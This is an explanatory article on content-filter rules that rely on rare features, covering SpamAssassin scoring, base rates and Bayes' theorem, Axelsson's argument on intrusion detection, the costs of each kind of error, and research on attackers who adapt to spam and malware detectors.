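# Filter rules that rely on rare features, and what happens when attackers adapt

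## Rules that rarely fire on harmless content

A content filter is software that allows or blocks individual items, such as emails, program files or prompts to a language model. Many filters rely partly on simple rules that check for a single feature. The feature need not be harmful itself, as long as it is common enough in malicious content and rare enough in harmless content to be worth acting on. Spam filtering, malware detection and language model filtering all use such rules but have no shared name for them. "Base-rate heuristic" is a descriptive label for these rules, not an established term.

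In email, the feature might be a malformed header. The header is the block of lines above a message that gives its sender, recipient and date. Ordinary mail programs write it correctly, but bulk-mailing software sometimes does not. In malware detection, the feature might be a compressed or encrypted program file, whose code a scanner cannot read directly. With a language model, it might be a prompt containing a long encoded string, which a human reader cannot understand until it is decoded. Filters looked for this kind of feature before chatbots existed. An early list of tests from SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, includes a rule for messages with a large block of hexadecimal code (data written in base-16 digits).

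The value of a rule based on a rare feature depends on how often the rule is right, how long attackers keep using the feature after filters start to catch it, and how much harm the rule's mistakes do.

### Two meanings of "base rate"

In most of the literature, "base rate" means the share of traffic that is malicious, such as the share of all email that is spam. In "base-rate heuristic", it means how often harmless content has the feature. Either rate can be high while the other is low.

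SpamAssassin's *Hit Frequencies* includes a sample of rule measurements, and one row shows two different base rates. The rule in that row checks whether the sending computer is on a list of open proxies, machines that relay traffic for anyone. It fired on 0.16% of the legitimate messages in the sample, which is the base rate of the feature. Spam made up 41.4% of the sample, which is the base rate in the usual sense. It is safer to call the first quantity the "benign hit rate" and the second the "prevalence".

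There are two more rates, and real counts make all four easier to remember. NIST's *spamasas*, a results sheet from the US standards agency's 2005 Text Retrieval Conference, records how SpamAssassin classified 318,483 messages with all its rules working together.

| Term | Meaning | SpamAssassin in 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | share of all items that are malicious | 113,129 of 318,483 (35.5%) |
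| Benign hit rate (false-positive rate) | share of harmless items flagged | 640 of 205,354 (0.31%) |
| Malicious hit rate (detection rate) | share of malicious items flagged | 110,675 of 113,129 (97.8%) |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are malicious | 110,675 of 111,315 (99.4%) |

The 640 legitimate messages that the filter flagged are false positives, and the 2,454 spam messages that it missed are false negatives. Those 640 messages are 0.31% of the legitimate mail but 0.57% of the flagged mail, and "the error rate" could mean either. SpamAssassin's *FP%/FN% Percentages* explains that its developers divide false positives by all legitimate mail and false negatives by all spam, so their "FP%" is the benign hit rate.

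Precision also depends on the proportion of mail that is spam. With the same hit rates on spam and on harmless mail, a filter would have lower precision in a mailbox with a smaller proportion of spam. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the drop.

### How SpamAssassin adds up its rules

SpamAssassin is a good example of base-rate heuristics because its developers publish the rules, the points each rule adds and much of the test data. It is still in use, and its maintainers released version 4.0.2 in August 2025 and continue to send out new rules between releases.

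Each rule carries a number of points. SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* explains that the filter adds up the points of every rule that matches a message and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold. The default threshold is 5, which SpamAssassin's developers describe in the manual as "quite aggressive" and suitable for a single user. They advise internet providers to set it to 8 or 10. They recommend against deleting flagged mail automatically, but say that anyone who insists on doing so should delete only messages that score 15 or above. The reason for this caution, according to Mason in *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy*, is that most people find a false positive much more serious than a false negative.

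Most rules are worth far less than the 5 points needed to mark a message as spam. In one list of tests that SpamAssassin's developers published, an invalid date scores 1.701 points in the simplest configuration, the greeting "Dear Friend" scores 2.683, and a subject line all in capitals scores 0.518. A message with all three totals 4.902, so it goes through if nothing else matches. A rule in this system can be wrong now and then, since one false match seldom blocks a legitimate message. A filter that blocks on a single feature needs a rule with a much lower benign hit rate, because every false match blocks a legitimate message.

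Developers set some points by hand, but software calculates most of them. According to SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, about 15 volunteers together sort roughly a million of their own messages, and a program then searches for the set of points that classifies the most messages correctly. The notes in a SpamAssassin score file give the target on the developers' own test mail as roughly one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages at the default threshold. On the mail in the 2005 conference, the version current at the time flagged about one legitimate message in 320.

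The textbook example, a malformed address in the "To" line, was worth between 0.9 and 2.1 points in the published list, depending on configuration. In the same score file, it is worth only 0.1, a fiftieth of the threshold, while the rule for an invalid date kept its points.

### What a rule must achieve before release

A new rule starts in a developer's "sandbox", a test area. Every night volunteers run the candidate rules over their sorted mail and submit the results. A developer who wants the rule in the main set then has three published criteria to meet, set out in SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*:

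- an S/O ratio ("spam over overall") of at least 0.95;
- hits on more than 0.25% of spam;
- hits on less than 1% of legitimate mail.

The S/O ratio is the spam hit rate divided by the sum of the two hit rates. If *s* is the percentage of spam that a rule hits and *h* the percentage of legitimate mail, then

S/O = *s* / (*s* + *h*).

A ratio of 0.95 means that *s* is 19 times *h*, which makes this criterion much stricter than the 1% limit for most rules. A rule that hits just over 0.25% of spam can hit at most about 0.013% of legitimate mail, or one message in 7,600. The 1% limit is stricter only for rules that hit more than 19% of spam. For example, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) found in *A Plan for Spam* that the word "click" appeared in 79.7% of the spam he had collected and in 1.2% of his legitimate mail. A rule based on that word would have an S/O ratio of 0.985 but fail the 1% limit.

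S/O equals precision only when spam and legitimate mail are equally common, although SpamAssassin's documentation treats the two as the same. The open-proxy rule above has an S/O of 0.955, but its percentages correspond to 90 spam messages and 6 legitimate ones, a precision of 0.94. The gap is small because 41% of the sample was spam. It would be far wider in traffic where one item in a thousand is malicious, and anyone who relied on an S/O figure from spam there would badly overrate the rule.

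The minimum on spam hits guards against trusting a high S/O that rests on only a few messages. Another rule in the same sample has an S/O of 1.000 but hit only four of 2,614 spam messages (0.153%). It hit none of the 3,703 legitimate messages, but its true hit rate on legitimate mail could still be as high as about 0.08% (95% confidence).

The developers treated all of these numbers as approximate. Duncan Findlay, one of the developers, called the figures "ball-park" and expected to tune them. By November 2006 the default minimum for spam hits had fallen sharply, to 0.02, according to *RFE* (Mason, 2006), a feature request. Mason stated no unit, but the limit for legitimate mail beside it is 1.00, which makes sense only as a percentage. A rule could therefore qualify by hitting one spam message in 5,000, but because the S/O minimum was still 0.95, such a rule could hit no more than one legitimate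 message in 95,000. Mason wanted a stricter option for automatically generated rules, requiring an S/O of 1.00 and no false positives.

The script that SpamAssassin's developers use to choose rules for release also requires most rules to qualify three days in a row. It exempts rules too new to have three days of results, so that the developers can respond quickly to a sudden outbreak of spam.

These hit rates are measured on test mail, which is cleaner than real mail. SpamAssassin's *Cleaning a Mail Corpus* requires the recipient to have sorted every message by hand, which keeps the labels accurate. But it also tells volunteers to leave out discussions of spam and the notices that mailing-list moderators receive, because such messages quote spam and would skew the results. These messages are legitimate and among the most likely to trigger a rule, so the measured benign hit rate is probably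 somewhat too low. Test mail can also be scarce. In May 2021, after users reported false positives from two rules aimed at bulk-mailing software, a developer noted in the score file that test mail for those rules was "thin or nonexistent". The developer removed the rules' fixed scores and sent the rules back for evaluation.

### Why people keep writing such rules

Such rules are quick to write and distribute. Graham wrote that "about one line of code" could filter out a "Dear Friend" opening or a shouting subject line, and acknowledged that this works at first. A developer who sees a new wave of spam in the morning can write a rule against it that day, and SpamAssassin's update system can distribute the rule potentially within minutes, whereas a new software release could take months.

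These rules are also easy to explain. Each SpamAssassin rule has a short description in plain English, such as "Subject is all capitals", so an administrator who wonders why a message was marked as spam can read the list of matches and dispute any that seem wrong.

Updating the rules can also make a large difference. Apache, the foundation that maintains SpamAssassin, keeps an undated results file that compares the filter before and after an update on the same 1,025,152 messages. The update reduced the share of spam that the filter missed from 50.0% to 17.2%, but raised the share of legitimate mail it flagged from 0.42% to 0.61%, an increase of 1,146 messages. Rules and points changed together, so the file does not show how much of the improvement came from the rules alone.

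Graham gave up on hand-written rules after about six months. The last few per cent of spam were very hard to recognise, and each tightening of the filter brought more false positives. He also objected to scoring with points because nobody, including the developer, knows what a point means, whereas a probability has a definite meaning. He proposed letting software learn from the user's own mail how strongly each word indicates spam. This method combines evidence better and can still use rare features, and Graham thought the most informative of them were worth including in the calculation.

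### Features that attackers can drop

The developers built their fast update system because rules "lose their effectiveness too quickly", according to another page of SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*. SpamAssassin's *Rule Life Cycle* treats this decline as normal attrition. The score file lists one rule that was once worth between 1.2 and 2.4 points. On May 1, 2015, its S/O ratio was 0.211, which means that it fired on legitimate mail nearly four times as readily as on spam. The developers cut its score to 0.001 points.

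This kind of decline does not prove that anyone reacted to the filter. A spam campaign may have ended, or legitimate senders may have started using the feature. Adaptation, in the strict sense, is a change that attackers make to their content *because* a filter catches it. It is harder to demonstrate than decline, and how fast it happens depends a good deal on how the feature helped the attacker.

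Some features are incidental, meaning that attackers happen to use them and can drop them without losing what they want. A malformed date, for example, is a mistake in the mailing software, and a spammer who corrects it can still deliver the message and sell the same product. Several SpamAssassin rules look for other incidental features, the patterns that particular spam tools leave in a message. These rules may work very well as long as spammers do not know about them or do not care.

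A required feature is one that an attacker cannot do without, or can replace only with great difficulty. Graham argued for filtering on content because spammers can get round any other barrier but "have to deliver their message". An advertisement for pills must somehow tell the reader that pills are for sale. The spammer can disguise the drug's name, but a disguise is itself a rare feature. SpamAssassin has rules for such disguises, and Graham noted that an altered spelling is far stronger evidence of spam than the ordinary word.

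Most features lie somewhere between these extremes, depending on how much an attacker loses by giving them up. In 2002, Graham predicted that good filters would eventually leave spammers with little more than a bland sentence and a link. Such a message could still get through, but he expected fewer people to answer it. By his figures, spam already drew at best 15 responses per million messages, compared with 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue. The other two examples, the compressed program file and the encoded prompt, likewise depend on what the attacker would lose by sending the plain version.

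## Bayes' theorem and the price of each kind of error

The precision of a rule depends on the prevalence, *p*, the malicious hit rate, *m*, and the benign hit rate, *b*. The product *pm* is the share of all items that are malicious and flagged, and (1 − *p*)*b* is the share that are harmless and flagged. Precision is the malicious part of the flagged total:

precision = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

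This is Bayes' theorem applied to a filter. It is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds that a flagged item is malicious = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *m*/*b*.

The odds that a flagged message is spam equal the odds of spam in the traffic multiplied by a factor that depends on the rule. In the 2005 conference test, a flag from SpamAssassin multiplied the odds by about 314, and 99.4% of the messages it flagged were spam. With the same filter, that share would be 76% in a mailbox with 1% spam and 24% in one with 0.1% spam.

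### Axelsson's argument

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied Bayes' theorem to software that searches a network's activity logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging an alarm by the quality of the detector without considering how rare the thing it detects is.

Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few dozen workstations and users. Its computers write about a million audit records a day, each a log entry for some action. Intruders make at most two attempts a day, and each attempt leaves traces in about ten records. So 20 records in a million come from intrusions, a prevalence of 0.00002.

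If a detector catches every intrusion and fires on one harmless record in 100,000, the odds that an alarm is real are 0.00002 to 0.00001, or two to one, so two alarms in three are real. If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions, precision falls to 58%. But if it catches everything and fires on one harmless record in 1,000, precision is about 2%. A small absolute rise in the benign hit rate therefore reduces precision far more than a large loss in detection does. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for an intrusion detector is its ability to suppress false alarms.

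In Axelsson's installation, a rule that only just met SpamAssassin's 1% limit would give about 500 false alarms for every real one, even if it caught every intrusion.

The main problem in this scenario is the proportion of alarms that are false, rather than the total number. Axelsson groups the day's records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so a benign hit rate of 1 in 100,000 means one false alarm a day, which anybody could check. At 1 in 1,000 there are 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop caring. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how people respond to intrusion alarms, so this part of the argument relies on an analogy with research in power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

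Axelsson also calculated the chance that a record is harmless when the detector raises no alarm. It is close to 100% whatever the detector does, because almost every record is harmless. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of records correctly.

Axelsson compared the required benign hit rate of 1 in 100,000 with three published evaluations. Anomaly detectors, which flag behaviour that is unusual for a user or program, had benign hit rates at least ten times too high. The best signature detectors, which look for known patterns of attack, came close to the target. Their results came from a test that used simulated traffic, run for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Axelsson could not check the data because of US export restrictions. The detectors did much worse on attacks they had not seen before. Their false alarms did not increase, but Axelsson suspected this was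 only because the testers had changed the attacks and left the harmless traffic as it was.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the first version of the argument, Axelsson (1999) warns designers to leave out any rule with even a remote chance of firing on harmless activity, including kinds of activity that do not exist yet. This warning applies directly to base-rate heuristics. Axelsson thought that improvised patterns in some commercial products would fail this test as soon as ordinary traffic changed. Generalizing a pattern to catch more variants of an attack raises the risk of false alarms further.

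The figures for the installation are guesses, and Axelsson called them subjective. Different guesses would change the required benign hit rate in proportion, but it would remain very low wherever attacks are rare. Such a low rate is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a rule fires on fewer than one in 100,000 harmless items, a developer must run it on about 300,000 of them without a false alarm.

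### An invented example: the encoded-blob rule

The numbers in this example are invented. A filter flags any item that contains a large block of encoded data, a "blob". It flags 60% of malicious items and 0.1% of harmless ones. Most attackers then stop using blobs, so the filter flags only 3% of malicious items. Harmless content stays the same, so the filter still flags 0.1% of it. The table shows the results for 10 million items when malicious content is rare and when it makes up half the traffic.

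| Prevalence | Malicious hit rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60% | 600 | 400 | 9,999 | 5.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 30 | 970 | 9,999 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 2 | 60% | 3,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 5,000 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 2 | 3% | 150,000 | 4,850,000 | 5,000 | 96.8% |

Email is close to the case where prevalence is one half. The security company Kaspersky's annual report, *Spam and phishing in 2025*, estimates that spam made up 44.99% of email worldwide in 2025, with a peak of 52.87% in November. These figures come from the company's own telemetry, and other mail streams may differ.

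When malicious items are rare, the rule performs poorly even before attackers adapt, with about 17 false alarms for every malicious item it catches. To reach 50% precision, it would have to flag no more than one in about 16,700 harmless items, or one in about 333,000 after attackers adapt.

At 50% prevalence, the rule looks excellent before attackers adapt and still looks good afterwards. After they adapt, it misses 97% of malicious items, but nearly 97% of what it flags is malicious. Its S/O ratio falls only from 0.998 to 0.968, and it still meets all three of SpamAssassin's criteria for a new rule. A developer can calculate precision from the flagged items alone, but someone has to find the malicious items the rule missed to notice that its hit rate has collapsed.

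Overall accuracy, the share of all items that a filter classifies correctly, is even less informative when attacks are rare. In the example with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, accuracy is 99.896% before attackers adapt and 99.890% after. A filter that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99.990%.

Real detectors show a similar effect. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) trained and tested two published methods for detecting malicious Android apps, using 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones each time. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, instead of from Chinese app stores, the accuracy of one method, DREBIN, fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but the share of malicious apps it caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. DREBIN had done better with the Chinese apps partly because it could tell the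 stores apart. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was a Google Play web address. No attacker had adapted here, but a feature with no necessary connection to malice had made the detector look better than it was.

### How often researchers neglect prevalence

In the same paper, Arp and colleagues examine how common such mistakes are in research. They selected 30 papers, all using machine learning, from the past decade of the four leading security conferences and had two reviewers check each one for ten pitfalls. One was the base-rate fallacy, which they illustrate with a detector that catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless items. With 100 harmless items for every attack, it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.

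The reviewers found this fallacy fully present in 10% of the papers. More than half the papers had a related fault, relying at least in part on performance measures that did not suit the application, for example because they hid low precision where attacks are rare.

The researchers who wrote the 30 papers thought the problem was bigger. Arp and colleagues contacted 135 of them and heard back from 49. Of those 49, 77% agreed that the base-rate fallacy occurs frequently in security papers, and 46% thought it was easy to avoid.

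The 10% leaves out papers in which the fallacy was only partly present, and the reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt. When partial cases are included, each of the ten pitfalls affected at least 17% of the papers. The 77%, by contrast, is an opinion about the whole field from people who had written 13 of the 30 papers. Arp and colleagues chose the papers as representative examples, not at random, so neither figure is a good estimate for security research in general. Still, the figures suggest that readers should look for the prevalence before trusting a published detection result.

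### When blocking is worth the cost

Precision alone does not settle whether a filter should block an item, because the two kinds of error seldom cost the same. Let *w* be the cost of one false positive, measured in false negatives. If an item has a probability *q* of being malicious, blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*w*, and letting it through has an expected cost of *q*. Blocking is cheaper when

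*q* > *w* / (1 + *w*).

If a false positive and a miss are equally bad, it is worth blocking anything with more than a 50% chance of being malicious. If a false positive is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 90%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1%.

Early spam researchers based the weight on what happens to a blocked message. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) counted a lost legitimate message as 999 missed spams if the filter deletes it, a figure implied by the 99.9% threshold in an earlier study. If the filter returns the message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, the weight is nine, because resending takes somewhat more work than deleting a spam message by hand. If the recipient does not mind giving senders that extra work, the weight is one. The paper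 argues that these weights are plausible but does not measure how much harm a lost message does.

They then tested a filter that estimates the probability of spam from the words in a message, treating each word as independent evidence. The test mail consisted of 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. To compare the filter with having no filter at all, they calculated a total cost ratio:

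total cost ratio = number of spam messages / (*w* × false positives + false negatives).

A ratio below 1 means the filter does more harm than good. The table gives the results for the version of the filter that reduced words to their base forms and ignored the most common words.

| Cost weight | Threshold for blocking | Spam caught | Precision | Total cost ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 82.78% | 99.49% | 5.66 |
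| 9 | 90% | 78.41% | 99.47% | 3.94 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 63.05% | 100.00% | 2.86 |

As the weight rises, the filter needs stronger evidence to block a message, so it catches less spam. The result at a weight of 999 is also fragile, because losing one legitimate message counts for more than letting through all 481 spam messages. The filter is therefore worth having only if it loses no legitimate mail, and of the vocabulary sizes the researchers tried, it achieved this only with 300 words. They concluded that the filter was not viable if it deleted what it blocked, but was useful with a safeguard such as resending. Ordinary mail would probably have been harder to filter, since it covers more topics than one mailing list. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* used personal email and reported a precision of 98.80% and a total cost ratio of 0.15 for one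 version of such a filter at the same weight. By that measure, using the filter was more than six times worse than using none.

SpamAssassin's developers use a weight between these extremes. In a results file for another rule update, Apache reports the total cost ratio with a weight of 50, which corresponds to a blocking threshold of 98%. On a sample of 143,982 messages, the update cut false positives from 238 to 64 and missed spam from 16,752 to 6,147, which raised the ratio from 2.7 to 8.2. With a weight of 999, the same counts would give ratios of 0.3 and 1.1, so the updated filter would be barely better than no filter.

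Commercial testers also penalise false positives more heavily than missed spam, but they weight error rates instead of individual messages. Virus Bulletin takes the percentage of spam caught and subtracts five times the percentage of legitimate mail flagged, with newsletters counting for less. A product needs a score of at least 98 to pass, according to Virus Bulletin's *Kaspersky Linux Mail Security VBSpam Results Summary 2013 2015*. In Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025), one product caught 99.758% of spam but flagged four legitimate messages, or 0.38%. It scored 97.884 and missed the award because of those four messages. Virus Bulletin still used a final score of this kind in September 2026.

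When a formula weights error rates, the trade-off between individual errors depends on how much of the mail is bad. If 45% of mail is spam, accepting a five-point rise in the share of spam missed to avoid a one-point rise in the share of legitimate mail lost means accepting about four missed spams for each legitimate message saved. If one item in 10,000 is malicious, a miss would count as about 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm under the same formula. That may be right for some attacks, but anyone who borrows the formula should choose that ratio deliberately.

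### Costs and the encoded-blob rule

For a filter that blocks on a single rule, the probability *q* is the rule's precision, so blocking is worthwhile when the weight *w* is smaller than the number of malicious items caught per false alarm. At 50% prevalence, the encoded-blob rule catches 600 malicious items per false alarm before attackers adapt and 30 after. Blocking is therefore worthwhile in both cases with a weight of 9, but only before adaptation with a weight of 50. With a weight of 999, it is not worthwhile even before adaptation, when the rule's precision is 99.8%.

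At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, blocking is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 17 times as harmful as a false alarm, or at least 333 times as harmful after attackers adapt. A filter for rare attacks can still use the rule if a flag leads to something less disruptive than blocking, such as a second check. If a second rule is 100 times as likely to fire on a malicious item as on a harmless one, and the two rules make their mistakes independently, an item that triggers both has odds of 6 to 1 of being malicious, a precision of 86%. The gain is smaller when the same harmless items tend to trigger both rules, as may happen if one unusual but legitimate program produces both features.

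Another option is to wait before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and calculates how long to wait. In its simulations, a simplified version of the waiting rule did better than several common policies. Waiting works well for a suspicious user who can be watched, but it helps less with a message or file that does its harm as soon as somebody opens it.

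### Hit rates that depend on the filter

All these calculations take the two hit rates as given. In the encoded-blob example, the fall from 60% to 3% was an assumption. Bayes' theorem shows how such a fall affects precision, but not whether or how quickly it will happen. Axelsson raised the problem without modelling it, noting that the makers of a commercial detector cannot keep its signatures secret and that the more skilled intruders will vary their techniques to avoid matching them.

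A falling hit rate also affects the choice of threshold. Suppose that attacks are rare and a miss does as much harm as 100 false alarms. While the encoded-blob rule catches 60% of malicious items, it raises 17 false alarms per catch, and blocking does less harm than not blocking. Once it catches 3%, it raises 333 false alarms per catch, and blocking does more harm than it prevents. If attackers dropped the feature because the filter began to block it, the defender's decision to block lowered the hit rate that had justified it.

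## Mathematical models of an opponent who adapts, and their tests on spam filters

Whether attackers drop a feature that a filter blocks depends on what they lose and gain by the change. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled this as a game between a spam filter and a spammer. Earlier methods could follow gradual changes in traffic, but did not allow for changes that the filter itself causes.

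### The players and their payoffs

The spammer moves by changing the features of spam messages and pays for each change. Legitimate messages stay as they are. The filter's designer moves by choosing how to classify messages. These are the payoffs in the main experiments:

| What happens | Filter's payoff | Spammer's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam gets through | −1 | 20 |
| The filter blocks spam | 1 | 0 |
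| Legitimate mail gets through | 1 | 0 |
| The filter blocks legitimate mail | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |

Because correct decisions also earn a point, the three penalties for blocking legitimate mail correspond to cost weights *w* of 5.5, 50.5 and 500.5.

The filter is the type Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested, in which each word raises or lowers a message's score. In the simplest version of the game, the spammer can only add words. Delivering a message is worth 20 to the spammer, and each added word reduces that gain by 1. If a message is 3 points over the blocking threshold and the most useful words each take off half a point, six words are enough, and the spammer still gains 14. A message 15 points over the threshold would need 30 words, which would reduce the gain by more than 20, so the spammer sends it unchanged. In general, the spammer looks for the changes that get the message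 through with the smallest reduction in gain, and makes them only if that reduction is less than the value of delivery.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a second filter on the assumption that the spammer does this. For each incoming message, the filter identifies the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into it and adds up their probabilities. If the spammer would have had no reason to change the message, the filter also adds the probability that spam looked like this from the start. It then applies Bayes' theorem as usual. A message that falls just below the old threshold and contains several words strongly associated with legitimate mail now looks suspicious, because disguised spam would have the same features.

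They tested both filters on mail that Androutsopoulos and colleagues had used, which included 481 spam messages. The table gives the results for the smallest penalty.

| What the spammer can do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the second filter | False positives (ordinary, second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 94 | not applicable | 2 |
| Add words | 481 | 93 | 2, 0 |
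| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2, 1 |

The ordinary filter went from catching about 80% of spam to catching none. The second filter recovered all of that loss when the spammer added words, and about three quarters of it when the spammer used synonyms. It also flagged fewer legitimate messages, because if spammers disguise their mail, a message that looks like undisguised spam is less likely to be spam.

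Both the collapse and the recovery are extreme cases. The spammer knows everything about the ordinary filter, which few real spammers do, but does not know that the second filter has replaced it. The second filter depends on information about the spammer's costs and gains. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), called these assumptions unrealistic.

In a longer version of the game, both sides kept adapting without reaching a stable state, and the filter's average payoff alternated between two values. Once spammers overused a set of words associated with legitimate email, the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. The spammers then stopped using them, so the words became signs of legitimate email again and the spammers went back to them.

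A hand-written rule could go through the same cycle. If spammers drop a feature and the developers then retire the rule, spammers can safely use the feature again. A rule that catches almost nothing may still be useful if it keeps spammers from going back to an easier method. Hit rates do not measure this deterrent effect, so developers who require a minimum hit rate on spam, as SpamAssassin's do, could remove such a rule.

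### Why high-volume senders change first

Dalvi and colleagues assign a cost to every change in every message, so the number of messages does not affect the spammer's decision. In practice, many changes take effort only once. For example, a spammer can correct a malformed date in the mailing software once, however many messages the software then sends.

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, cite an estimate that a spammer can profit from a $50 product with a response rate of 0.001%. At that rate, a million delivered messages bring in ten sales, or $500. Suppose that a filter blocks every message with the malformed date and that fixing the software costs $200. The fix recovers $5,000 for a spammer who sends 10 million messages, but only $50 for one who sends 100,000, who is better off not making it. The break-even point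 is 400,000 messages. It rises to 4 million if the filter protects only a tenth of the recipients, so a feature may keep working longer in a filter that few people use.

The general condition also covers features that help the sender. Let *N* be the number of messages, *v* the value of a delivered message with the feature, *u* its value without the feature, *m* the share of messages with the feature that the filter blocks, and *F* the one-off cost. If the filter lets every changed message through, changing is worthwhile when

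*N* × (*u* − (1 − *m*)*v*) > *F*.

For an incidental feature, *u* equals *v*, and any sender with enough volume will drop it. Suppose instead that the feature is a link to a shop, that only a tenth as many people buy without it, and that the filter blocks half the messages that have it. A message is then worth an average of 0.5*v* with the link and 0.1*v* without it, so no sender gains by dropping the link, whatever the volume.

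The number of messages a sender sends matters only in combination with the value of each one. A fraudster who hopes to get $10,000 from one message to a company's accounts department would also pay $200 to fix the software, so low-volume senders keep a detected feature longer only if each of their messages is worth little.

The same reasoning applies to the number of test messages a spammer sends to study a filter. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 was reasonable for a spammer who wants to get 10 million messages past the filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts.

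A sudden fall in a rule's hit rate may come from a single sender. For example, one spammer might send 10 million messages and fifty others 100,000 each, all with the same malformed date. If the large spammer fixes the software, the share of spam with the malformed date drops from 100% to 33%, although the other fifty have changed nothing.

### A published rule changes what it judges

In the spam game only the spammer adapts. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a more general case in which an institution publishes a rule and anyone it judges can respond. In its example, a school selects pupils by the number of books in their homes. The number of books predicts success at school, but once parents know the rule they can buy books that nobody reads. The school then applies the rule to a different population from the one that supplied the data.

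The school can allow for this if it knows how far parents will go. Suppose it wants households that would have at least 100 books anyway, and parents will buy up to 40 to get a place. If the school asks for 100 books, households with only 60 can qualify. If it asks for 140, only households that already had at least 100 can. The school then picks the right pupils, but families with between 100 and 139 books have to buy some they do not want.

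Legitimate senders can also adapt to a public spam rule. A company whose newsletter triggers the rule may rewrite the newsletter, which lowers the benign hit rate while spammers lower the malicious hit rate. Measurements of both rates made before the rule's release may therefore be wrong afterward. Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions.

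A simple threshold is easy to adjust, but the best response to strategic behaviour can be hard to find. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for some cost functions, finding even a close approximation to the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it can also be hard to find a rule that is only locally best, meaning that no small change would improve it.

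### Features that an attack needs

Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. Their model heavily penalized removing a link to malware, because a review without the link is useless to the spammer. Even when spammers adapted only a little, the method classified reviews more accurately than a standard classifier.

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) formally defines required features for malicious PDF files, calling them "conserved features". An attacker cannot change a conserved feature alone without breaking the file's malicious function. The part of a PDF that starts an embedded script is likely to be a conserved feature.

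The researchers found that standard statistical methods could not identify these conserved features. A strong statistical signal often results from what they call attacker "laziness". For example, whether a PDF names an author may separate malicious files from harmless ones very well, but an attacker can add a name in seconds. A conserved feature, meanwhile, may also be common in harmless files, since many ordinary documents contain scripts.

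This is a serious problem for base-rate heuristics. The feature must be rare in harmless content for the rule to be precise, and necessary to the attack for the rule to last. There may be no feature that meets both conditions.

Tong and colleagues tested existing PDF detectors against an automated attack that alters malicious files and checks that they still work. The table shows how many times out of 100 malicious files the attack failed against each of two detectors that rely on the file's structure.

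| Detector | Original | Retrained on simulated changes | Retrained on the attack itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 98 |

The simulation changed the features directly, regardless of whether the resulting file would work. Holding the conserved features fixed in the simulation significantly improved robustness. Detectors retrained on the attack itself had excellent results against that attack but were fragile against others.

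Retraining on simulated changes made Hidost more robust, and it still did well by a measure that averages over all thresholds. But it caught significantly less malware than before when the benign hit rate had to stay below 1%, and Axelsson's target rate for rare attacks was a thousand times lower than that.

### Scores that extra content cannot lower

An attacker who cannot remove a feature may still be able to outweigh it. Many detectors add up evidence on both sides, so enough harmless-looking material can cancel the evidence of malice. A monotone classifier prevents this. If item *B* has every feature of item *A* and some others besides, then

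score(*A*) ≤ score(*B*).

A base-rate heuristic that blocks on a single feature is monotone, because adding text to a message does not remove its encoded data. A points system is monotone if none of its rules subtract points. The filter in the spam game was not monotone, because words typical of legitimate mail lowered a message's spam score.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes two ways to make a detector robust. One is to use any classifier with only features that attackers find hard to change. The other is to use a monotone classifier with features that attackers can only increase. The paper also proves that every robust classifier is equivalent to a monotone classifier applied to suitably processed features.

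A monotone classifier cannot count anything as evidence that an item is harmless. A legitimate program's normal features therefore cannot offset one odd feature, and the developer has to accept either more false positives or a higher threshold that lets more malware through. Incer and colleagues (2018) built a monotone malware detector and reported a drop of about 13% in the detection rate, which they regarded as the trade-off for security.

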